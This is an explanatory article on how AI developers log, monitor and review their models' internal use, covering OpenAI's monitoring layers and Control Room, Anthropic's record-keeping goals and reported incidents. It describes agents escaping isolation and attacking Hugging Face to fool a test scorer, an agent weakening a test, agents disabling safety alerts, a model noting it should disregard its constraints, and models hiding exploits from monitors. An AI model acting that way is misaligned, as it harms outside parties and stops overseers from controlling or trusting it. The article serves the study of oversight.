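# Internal oversight of AI development: logging, alignment assessments, interpretability and the pressure to deploy

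## What is internal oversight of AI development, and why does it matter before release?

Internal oversight of AI development is how an AI developer finds out what its models and staff do while it builds new systems, and acts on what it learns. It includes records of the models' activity, the people and software that read those records, tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and the decision to continue, restrict or stop. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own models had done it.

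Developers normally use their newest model inside the company well before customers can use it. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers the use of some research models that are never released. The model usually works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser.

Agents do this in three settings. One is daily work, where staff give them coding and research tasks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that this work now includes safety research and training new models. An agent may therefore write part of the software later used to contain it, or help judge a safety test of its successor.

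Problems can also arise during training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including any forbidden shortcuts.

Developers also run evaluations to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it will need. They may deliberately leave out some of the public product's protections during these tests, because they cannot measure how good a model is at cyberattacks if it refuses to attempt one. A capable model can therefore be at its least restrained during testing, before it is released.

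### Why the risk begins before release

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues for companies that must report on such use. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced offensive cybersecurity abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Any safeguard that began with the announcement would not have covered what the model did during that time.

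Maheshwari and colleagues write that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them. They argue that outsiders can see so little of how companies use their best models that regular reports may be one of the few ways to catch these risks early. However, the reports still depend on what the developers themselves have found.

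A small episode at OpenAI suggests that a model can do harm outside the company before it has any outside users. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the model took part in an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model got around the restrictions on outside access and made one.

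OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it, and a string of later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. The damage was slight because the submission revealed only a useful trick. But an unreleased model had acted in public against its instructions, and OpenAI could not take the result back. OpenAI also admits that its tests before deployment had missed this kind of behaviour, which it found by monitoring a limited group of users. It paused access to the model and later restored it with new safeguards.

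### Adler's argument for watching internal use

The case for this kind of monitoring predates these events. In April 2025, Steven Adler, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* on his own site. He argued that companies were using powerful unreleased models for important work, such as writing security-critical code, largely without monitoring them.

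Adler argues that testing AI is more like working on a new pathogen than testing a car. A car maker can drive a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians outside them, but a pathogen can escape a biology laboratory if containment lapses. Similarly, a model that helps write the security code around it might use that role to escape. A reader replied that test flights would be a better comparison, since parts can be checked indoors but the whole aircraft must eventually fly over people. Adler answered that he wanted to convey not only the harm to outsiders but also that a breach of containment might be impossible to repair.

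Adler therefore argued that companies should at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of trouble such as scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not give it), and follow up what they find. He thought that as models grow more capable, companies would probably also need real-time controls that can interrupt the most urgent cases. In his view, companies should monitor internal use even if they trust their staff completely, because the model itself may be the source of the trouble. He acknowledged that some companies might be reluctant to monitor everything, but thought they could still take useful steps in the meantime.

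The factual half of Adler's argument was weaker than the practical half, because he relied on public materials and assumed that a company could not see all its internal use unless it specifically said it could. A company's silence is poor evidence that it does nothing, but it is a reasonable basis for asking what the company does. By August 2026, OpenAI had said it was monitoring most of its internal coding agents.

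### From record to decision

Under Adler's minimum, a developer records what its models do, reviews the records and responds. In a fuller system of oversight, the developer also assesses the model's behaviour and looks inside the model after the review, before deciding how to respond.

Internal oversight relies on logs, which are stored records of what a model received, wrote and did. A transcript is the log of one session, with the prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results in order. The reasoning text, which a model writes before it acts or answers, is called the chain of thought. It is often the most revealing part of a transcript, because it can contain the model's stated reason for an action that would otherwise look like a mistake.

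Large developers produce far more transcripts than their staff could read, so they use automated monitors, usually other AI models, to read transcripts and flag the worrying ones. As GovAI describes the practice, people then examine the flagged transcripts, judge whether the concern is real and choose a response. How much this can catch depends first on coverage, the share of a developer's internal model use that monitors review.

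Monitoring covers what a model has done. An alignment assessment is a structured examination of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including when it might gain by not doing so. Interpretability studies the model's internal computations rather than its behaviour. Developers need it because nobody writes these systems line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that making a model is closer to growing something than to designing it. Google DeepMind uses interpretability to look for differences between the reasoning a model puts into words and its internal state. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, expects to rely more on such techniques because "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard".

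All of this has an effect only if the findings reach someone who has the authority to stop a test, hold back a model or delay a release, and who uses them. That person usually works for the developer. Axios notes that US federal regulation is very light and that the companies themselves decide when to report worrying behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a round of cybersecurity evaluations that used tens of thousands of agents. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Over the following days some of them found ways around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

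The best count comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three investigators belong to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third to Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. These 700 ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

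No person had told the agents to do this, and they apparently did it just to pass a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to pass. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked, which the agents were trying to fool. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had the flag by cheating and OpenAI's scorer did not make the further check that they were trying to get past.

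The transcripts also show why developers want to read the chain of thought. One agent noted that attacking an outside company's systems fell outside its intended scope, then wrote, as quoted by Axios, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few others wrote that the activity was unethical and did not take part. The reasoning text shows that at least some of the attackers had not misunderstood the task, which a reviewer who saw only the commands might have missed.

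Hugging Face found the intrusion first, through a detection system that uses AI to sort security signals, and made it public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents and a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not know whose model was behind the attack. At OpenAI, the agents had turned back to the company's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, which set off a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. OpenAI's detection delay, the time between an action and its discovery by someone who can respond, was about nine days from the start of the attack, including four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

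OpenAI had monitors for this kind of misconduct, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI reports that they read the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in a significant majority of its internal coding work. When the company later applied them to the records of the evaluations, they readily flagged the activity. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards of the public product. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, adding the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The same model may therefore be much safer in a customer's hands than in its developer's laboratory, and an assessment of the public version would be weak evidence of the danger inside the laboratory.

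Switched-off monitors were only part of the failure. An internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. When sustained agent activity brought down an internal service on 4 July, the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the evaluations resume. The people in charge of that response did not know what the agents' messages meant, though colleagues had seen such messages weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Wider monitoring would have produced another warning, probably a clearer one, but someone would still have had to connect it with the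 others and stop the test.

Most of what is known about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at the company, took no payment and read transcripts themselves, so OpenAI is not the only source for the number of agents and the account of their motives. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of its investigation.

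The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A review timed to a product launch would have come late for Mythos Preview, but this model would never have had one. The Next Web raises the same problem with the law, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover this kind of model. OpenAI paused part of its training after the incident and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in evaluations where its more capable models use tools, whether or not it plans to sell them.

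## What does a developer record about its own models?

At first nobody connected Hugging Face's log of the July attack with the transcripts at OpenAI. Evidence at a single developer can be just as scattered, because different systems keep different records of the same work.

### One coding session in seven records

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to repair a program that prepares training data. One of the program's automated tests keeps failing, and she tells the agent to fix the program without changing the test. Forty minutes later the agent reports that the test passes, but it has made the test easier and left the program unchanged.

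The simplest record contains only prompts and outputs, which include the engineer's request, any standing instructions from the company, and the agent's answer. A reviewer can learn from these what the agent was supposed to do and what it claimed to have done. They would not reveal the problem here, because the agent's report that the test passes is true.

The reasoning text may explain why the agent acted as it did. If the agent wrote that it could not find the fault and that an easier test would pass, it took the shortcut deliberately, and the company would have reason to check its other work. The agent might instead have lost track of the instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and it trained its long-running model to remember them better.

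Tool calls record what the agent did, in what order, and what each tool returned. They show when the agent opened and edited the test file, so a reviewer could find the edit even if the reasoning text were missing or misleading.

An agent's code changes remain on record after its session ends, because software teams normally keep every version of their code. A reviewer can compare the code before and after a change, find out who approved it and undo it. This record is more important when agents work on the company's own safeguards. However, an engineer may submit an agent's work under her own name, and unless the company labels such changes, a later reader may not realise that a model wrote them.

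Network logs list the connections that a computer made, and access logs list which accounts opened which systems. Other machines keep these logs, and the agent does not normally write them, so a reviewer can use them to check the transcript. If the agent had also downloaded a software package during the session, the network log would show where the package came from and whether the agent had contacted anything else. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that in sensitive work at OpenAI, an automated investigator compares the transcript with these logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

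A reviewer would need the model's training data and rewards, the scores that software gave its attempts during training, to find out where the agent's habit came from. If the software gave the highest score whenever the tests passed, and some attempts passed because the model had changed the tests, training may have strengthened the habit.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its past safety targets, the company systematically checked a representative sample of training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, its public statement of how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also flagged nothing. But Anthropic had designed the check to find flagrant conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it might miss subtler problems,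 such as a scoring rule that slightly favours easier tests.

The company also needs to know which version of the model did the work. Developers revise their internal models often, and a new version may behave differently from the last. If the company knows the version, it can search that version's other sessions for the same shortcut and check that the model in use is the one that went through its safety tests. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked companies a similar question about their public releases.

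### From storage to a stop

Even if the company keeps all seven records, the easier test is still in use. A person or program has to read the transcript and recognise the edit as a breach. An alert then has to reach someone who can stop the agent or undo its work, and that person has to act. A company can complete any of these steps without taking the next one.

OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 came at different points along this path. The June alert did not lead to a stop, and its monitors were not reading the July transcripts.

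Some systems combine several of these steps. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model reads the whole session as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user. The user examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. In the invented session, that user would be the engineer. She knows the task best, but she also wants the program working, so the company might reasonably ask someone else to judge a serious alert.

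### What companies reported in 2025

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies could tick a box if they required logging of all inputs and outputs whenever many of their teams used a new model, and kept the logs for at least 30 days. There were separate boxes for analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity and for live monitoring with automatic changes to suspicious outputs.

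In the summer 2025 answers that the Future of Life Institute published, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, ticked all of these. xAI ticked only logging. OpenAI ticked none and referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. That policy requires extra safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" capability level, but OpenAI said it had no such model. Its models have since reached that level in cybersecurity, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

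The winter answers were no clearer, and no company claimed to analyse all its internal interactions. OpenAI again referred to its framework. The Future of Life Institute's table appears to show that Z.ai ticked logging but no longer ticked the analysis of all interactions, that xAI ticked limits on access and protections against misuse but not logging, and that Google DeepMind left the question blank. Anthropic wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

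This is weak evidence of what the companies did. The survey covered what they required, so a company might have kept more records than its rules called for. Companies could also skip questions, and if a company ticked a box in summer but not in winter, that may be because a different employee filled in the form. Still, the winter answers did not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic kept complete records of internal use.

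Z.ai, the company with the most ticks, also had little published policy to support them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, credited Z.ai with some protection against threats from internal deployment but noted that it still had no published safety framework. OpenAI had become much more open by October 2026, when it described its layered system for reviewing internal traffic in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

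### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. It wants to keep comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. Its reasons include preventing theft and sabotage, keeping to Claude's Constitution and making sure that no person or model has manipulated training.

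In the invented session, the team that runs the coding agent might hold the transcript, the engineer's own team the code changes, and security staff the network logs. If these records were centralised, a reviewer could search them together and would have a better chance of noticing that the agent reported a repair minutes after editing the test. Centralised records might also have helped the OpenAI staff who dealt with the outage of 4 July without knowing what their colleagues had already seen.

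Anthropic has not publicly defined the "critical" activities this goal covers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the engineer's repair would count. The goal's title also commits the company only to moving toward the state it describes. Later in the same document, Anthropic says it expects to have achieved most of its goals, including this one, by the time its systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is about when it expects to need the records most. It considers that level of capability plausible as soon as early 2027.

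Anthropic has published very little about its progress towards this goal. The goal has the same wording in the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) posted in May as in the October version. By 19 October the company had listed twelve updates to the roadmap, none of which concerned this goal. The nearest thing to evidence of progress is work on the integrity of records, which Anthropic reported under a separate security project.

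Anthropic says it redacts the public version of its roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The public text does not show what Anthropic cut from any particular goal. Outsiders can hold the company to a date, but they have no measure of whether it has succeeded.

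### Can anyone trust the records?

A central record is of little use if someone can alter it unnoticed, and the people and models under review may have reasons to do so. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The disclosure concerned alerts rather than stored transcripts, but a developer should not assume its agents will leave transcripts alone.

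Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. A digital signature is a short code that software computes from the data and a secret key. If anyone changes the data afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A reviewer of the invented session could therefore check that the agent's stored words were the ones the system had signed.

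Anthropic reports that signing has already caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. This suggests that the check works in daily operation, but does not show how well it would withstand a capable attacker.

A signature of this kind does not by itself show which model produced the words. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs came from a specific set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns input into output. Anthropic calls this inference verification, where inference means running a trained model to produce output.

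The project responds to Anthropic's concern that a very sophisticated attacker might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker's aims. The transcript might then be genuine but come from a different model from the one Anthropic had tested. Anthropic originally called the project "provable inference", but dropped the name because it now thinks there are several ways to gain high confidence in the integrity of a model's output.

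Both checks concern where a record came from. In the invented session, the signature would match and the weights would be the right ones even though the agent had changed the test. Neither check can reveal a session that the company never recorded. To notice one, the company would need to compare the transcripts with a separate list of everything its models were doing.

### OpenAI's Control Room

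OpenAI announced something close to such a list on 9 November 2026. Its *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them quickly. OpenAI says the system connects every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job a researcher starts must first get a unique number from Control Room. Any job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which usually means a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Each time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A person or a monitor can stop the job by having that permission withdrawn, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds.

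OpenAI can therefore look up which research jobs are running and connect each agent's work to an argument for its safety. How useful this is depends on the argument. A safety case for the July evaluations might simply have stated as an assumption that the agents could not reach the internet, but reviewers could then have checked that assumption against the warnings from May.

OpenAI put the stop control in the software that runs its models because research code is spread across many teams and changes too often to carry critical protections. The stop does not depend on the researcher's program behaving properly. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the program may keep running after the stop, although it can no longer get output from the model. Staff may still have to deal with whatever the job had already started.

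If Control Room fails, the models are blocked until Control Room recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule applied first to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, since an incomplete register could give false reassurance.

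The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction to stop, so a faster switch would barely have shortened OpenAI's detection delay in July. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### Storage, confidentiality and staff privacy

Internal use now produces a great deal of text. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

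That text still takes little space to store. If a million tokens cost $10, for example, $600 buys 60 million tokens. At roughly four characters each, they come to about 240 megabytes, which would fit easily on a phone. Much of the text would be repetition, because agents reread the same files. Activations would take up far more space, because a large model computes many thousands of internal numbers for every token.

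Reading the records costs more than storing them. eWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If the same proportion held for the median researcher's agents, monitoring them would cost about $120 a day. A developer could plausibly cite that cost as a reason not to read everything, but it would hardly justify failing to store the text.

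The developer also has to decide how long to keep transcripts. In 2026, about seven weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the company's discovery of its part in the attack. Deleting transcripts after 30 days, the period in the Future of Life Institute's survey, would have destroyed the evidence from May before the company understood why it mattered.

Keeping transcripts longer increases the damage a leak could do. They may contain anything an agent read, including unreleased research, passwords and customers' data. Anthropic hopes to use a central archive of transcripts to catch thieves, but those thieves would also find the archive valuable.

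Outsiders who use a developer's models have their own reasons to object to logging. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they log what external evaluators do during pre-release tests, and one possible answer was that they keep no such logs, to protect the evaluators' intellectual property. Not keeping these logs also has a safety benefit, because a developer that keeps the test questions might train its next model on them, even by accident.

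Anthropic has faced a similar conflict over customer data. It promises many customers "zero data retention", but says that doing this for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It finished an internal report on the problem in March 2026 and decided in May not to set a new public goal. Instead, it began a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, for safety reasons.

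Employees probably have less room to negotiate than customers do. A log of an engineer's prompts also records her working day, including her mistakes, her half-formed ideas and anything personal she typed. Anthropic's goal explicitly covers human insiders as well as models, but its public roadmap does not specify who may read records about staff, how long the company will keep them or whether managers may use them to judge performance. It would help somewhat if AI read the records first and people then opened only the sessions it flagged.

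The hardest case is an employee preparing a complaint about safety. Software that looks for unusual behaviour by insiders may flag her as someone preparing a leak, since both might collect documents outside their normal work. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies let staff report concerns anonymously, with technical measures to protect their identity. A complete record of staff activity would make that protection harder to provide. A developer could reduce the risk by forbidding the use of monitoring records to identify people who complain, and by logging every search of those records.

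## How are the records reviewed, and what has review caught?

Developers review transcripts in stages because almost everything their agents do is harmless. Even a monitor that makes very few mistakes will raise far more false alarms than true ones, and someone has to tell them apart.

### Why one monitor is not enough

Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor reads them all, catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand of its flags are correct. If a person took ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours, or about 42 working weeks.

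The developer could raise the monitor's threshold for flagging an action. To get down to 100 false alarms, though, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 100,000, and a threshold that high would probably make it miss more harmful actions too.

A second reviewer usually works better. Suppose it checks only what the monitor flagged, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 108 cases, about 8 of them harmful, which a person can check in 18 hours. The second reviewer can also be much more thorough because it checks only about a thousandth of the actions, so the developer can use a thousand times as much computing power on each one for the same total.

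However, each reviewer misses some harmful actions. The monitor alone missed 1 in 10, and the pair miss about 2. If a third reviewer had the same error rates, staff would receive about 7 of the 10 harmful actions and one false alarm, so they would waste almost no time but would never hear about the other 3 harmful actions.

The assumption that the second reviewer can clear 99% of the false alarms is also optimistic. The harmless sessions that a monitor wrongly flags are likely to be ones that do look suspicious, such as an authorised security test. To clear them, the second reviewer needs information that the monitor did not use.

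### From a cheap screen to a person

In early 2026, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor read the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents after their sessions ended and sent suspicious cases to people. By 29 October 2026, when OpenAI published a longer account, the system had more stages, and a case could pass through four automated layers before it reached a person.

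For part of its traffic, OpenAI starts its review with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes need little extra compute because the model has to produce the activations anyway. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed this layer to catch as many possible risks as it can, even if that means some false alarms. This makes sense for a first layer, since a later layer can dismiss a false alarm but may never receive a case that the probes miss.

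According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random sample of the traffic they did not flag. Random sampling can reveal common failures but is likely to miss rare ones. For example, if the probes had missed one harmful action among 10 million, a hypothetical sample of one action in a hundred would have a 1% chance of including it.

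In the next layer, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning text and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted. It would need that context to judge the invented example of the engineer's session, in which the agent made a failing test easier to pass. Coding agents routinely edit test files, and this edit was a breach only because the engineer had forbidden it.

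If this reviewer flags the case, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Knowing the purpose should remove many false alarms, because breaking into a computer, which would otherwise be a serious incident, may be the assigned task in a cybersecurity test. Reading the whole history can also reveal a problem that no single step shows. For example, an agent might find an employee's password during permitted work and use it hours later for something else.

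OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent that has escaped its isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. For example, the company would want to know how often agents exaggerate their progress.

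For sensitive work, OpenAI adds the comparison with network logs described earlier, and the investigator can consult information from previous incidents. If the investigator alerts a person, that person can examine the affected systems and contain the damage. Some critical alerts automatically pause the agent's work in the meantime.

Even after this filtering, Diario TI reports, false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts active for all its work at all times. The company is developing a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert in time. OpenAI would depend less on a quick human response, but each false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt research.

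### Acting first, reviewing later

Most of this review takes place after the agent has acted, which GovAI calls offline monitoring. Anthropic uses offline monitoring, and its filters can discard some flagged transcripts before a person sees them.

Offline monitoring cannot prevent the first harmful action, but it can prevent later ones if it detects the first quickly. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that in July the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours. Staff could have prevented most of that work if they had learned of the intrusion in its first hour, but a daily report might have reached them too late.

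Another reason OpenAI keeps review separate from training is that a model given a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting a scoring rule without mentioning the exploit in their reasoning. So when a monitor flags an attempt during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data.

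This protects the reasoning text as evidence, but if the flagged behaviour earned a high score, training may keep strengthening it until someone corrects the scoring or stops the run. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on people to act on what the monitors find.

### What OpenAI's monitors have found

OpenAI tested its expanded system on the July incident by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with the current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to step in.

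That is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. The replay shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence for an early alert, but it is weaker evidence that the monitors would recognise a different kind of attack.

A replay also cannot show how staff would have responded. The warnings in May and June had not led OpenAI to stop its evaluations. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have helped only if the person who received it had understood it and been willing to stop the evaluation.

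A case from September 2026 is better evidence because it was a real escape during normal operation. A model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, so the team could investigate during the run, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

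In July, OpenAI took about nine days to discover its part in the attack. In September, a person was looking at the evidence within about 18 minutes, and the company stopped work because of what its staff found. This is a large improvement, but only a single case. OpenAI cannot report the detection delay for an escape it never noticed, so the cases it publishes will tend to make its monitoring look faster than it is.

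The monitors also read ordinary internal work, where the problems may be less dramatic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains an incident the company had disclosed earlier, in which an agent disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. According to OpenAI, the agent had misunderstood the user, but a misunderstanding can disable an alert as effectively as a deliberate attempt to escape oversight.

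OpenAI now publishes some of its findings under a voluntary scheme. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The company found the behaviour during training or evaluation, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

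In one report, an unreleased research model added instructions to its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. It also wrote that it should be free of the roles that constrain other chatbots. A second report describes an agent that, to obtain a citation, uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. That agent seems to have overstepped in pursuit of its task. The first model's notes are harder to explain that way, and they are potentially more serious because the model might follow them if it rereads them later.

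These reports show what kinds of misbehaviour occur but not how common they are. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, told NPR that the process was a step in the right direction but remained internal and voluntary.

OpenAI also tracks the flags during reinforcement learning to see whether a new kind of misbehaviour is emerging, and considers them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a training run. Flags may rise because the model has become worse, because it received different tasks, or because OpenAI improved the monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings make models harder to compare, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them.

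Some critics doubt that finding and fixing such cases will make models safe in the long run. In July, after OpenAI described its long-running model's failures, the AI blogger thezvi warned that a developer that patches one issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb." For example, repairs might remove only the behaviour that monitors can recognise. The developer would then see fewer flags and might conclude that the model had become safer, even though the undetected behaviour remained.

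OpenAI patched the model and also used the failures to build new evaluations, which should help it notice if a later model fails in the same way. The evaluations do not resolve the objection about kinds of failure that neither the monitors nor the tests have yet revealed.

### What outsiders would need to know

A list of successes cannot show how good a monitoring system is, because a system that catches very little could produce the same list as one that catches nearly everything. An outsider would need to know what share of harmful actions the system catches and how quickly. The GovAI report, written during a 2026 fellowship, argues that outsiders cannot work this out from Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures. Its author was not aware of any other company that had published information about offline monitoring of its internal agents.

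Developers cannot measure this share from real incidents alone, because they do not know about the ones they missed. They therefore use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Since developers know where the harm is, they can count how many of these attacks the monitors flag.

GovAI recommends five disclosures, four of which are figures:

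- Coverage, with a separate figure for each type of internal deployment.
- The share of synthetic attacks that the automated system sends to a person.
- The share of those attacks that the person then escalates.
- The detection delay.
- Evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble what a real misaligned model might do, without which the detection figures would mean little.

At the time of the GovAI report, Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a human reviewer. The second number could be much lower. If a monitor flagged 95 of 100 attacks and a later filter discarded 40 of those 95 as false alarms, the published figure would be 95%, but reviewers would see only 55 attacks.

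OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently flagged. But employees may notice only the most obvious misbehaviour. If they had flagged 20 of 100 harmful actions, a monitor that caught those 20 and missed the other 80 would have produced the same result.

Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including GPT-6 Astra have gained more control since early 2026 over what their chain of thought reveals. This weakens one defence of OpenAI's figure, which is that a model would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor and would probably reveal the plan in its chain of thought.

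OpenAI's October account covers more of what GovAI asked for. For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model uses tools. It says it also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and most of the work done by a wider group of capable models. These statements are much clearer than its 2025 survey answers. But OpenAI doesn't give a percentage for "most", and a policy that monitors should read certain work does not prove that they always do.

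The October account gives less information about detection. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. Diario TI notes that the company gave no detection rates. OpenAI did report that monitors built on one of its models caught significantly more than monitors built on two others, but part of that advantage came from instructions it had optimised for the better-performing model. The comparison can help OpenAI choose a monitor, but outsiders can't use it to work out how many attacks that monitor misses.

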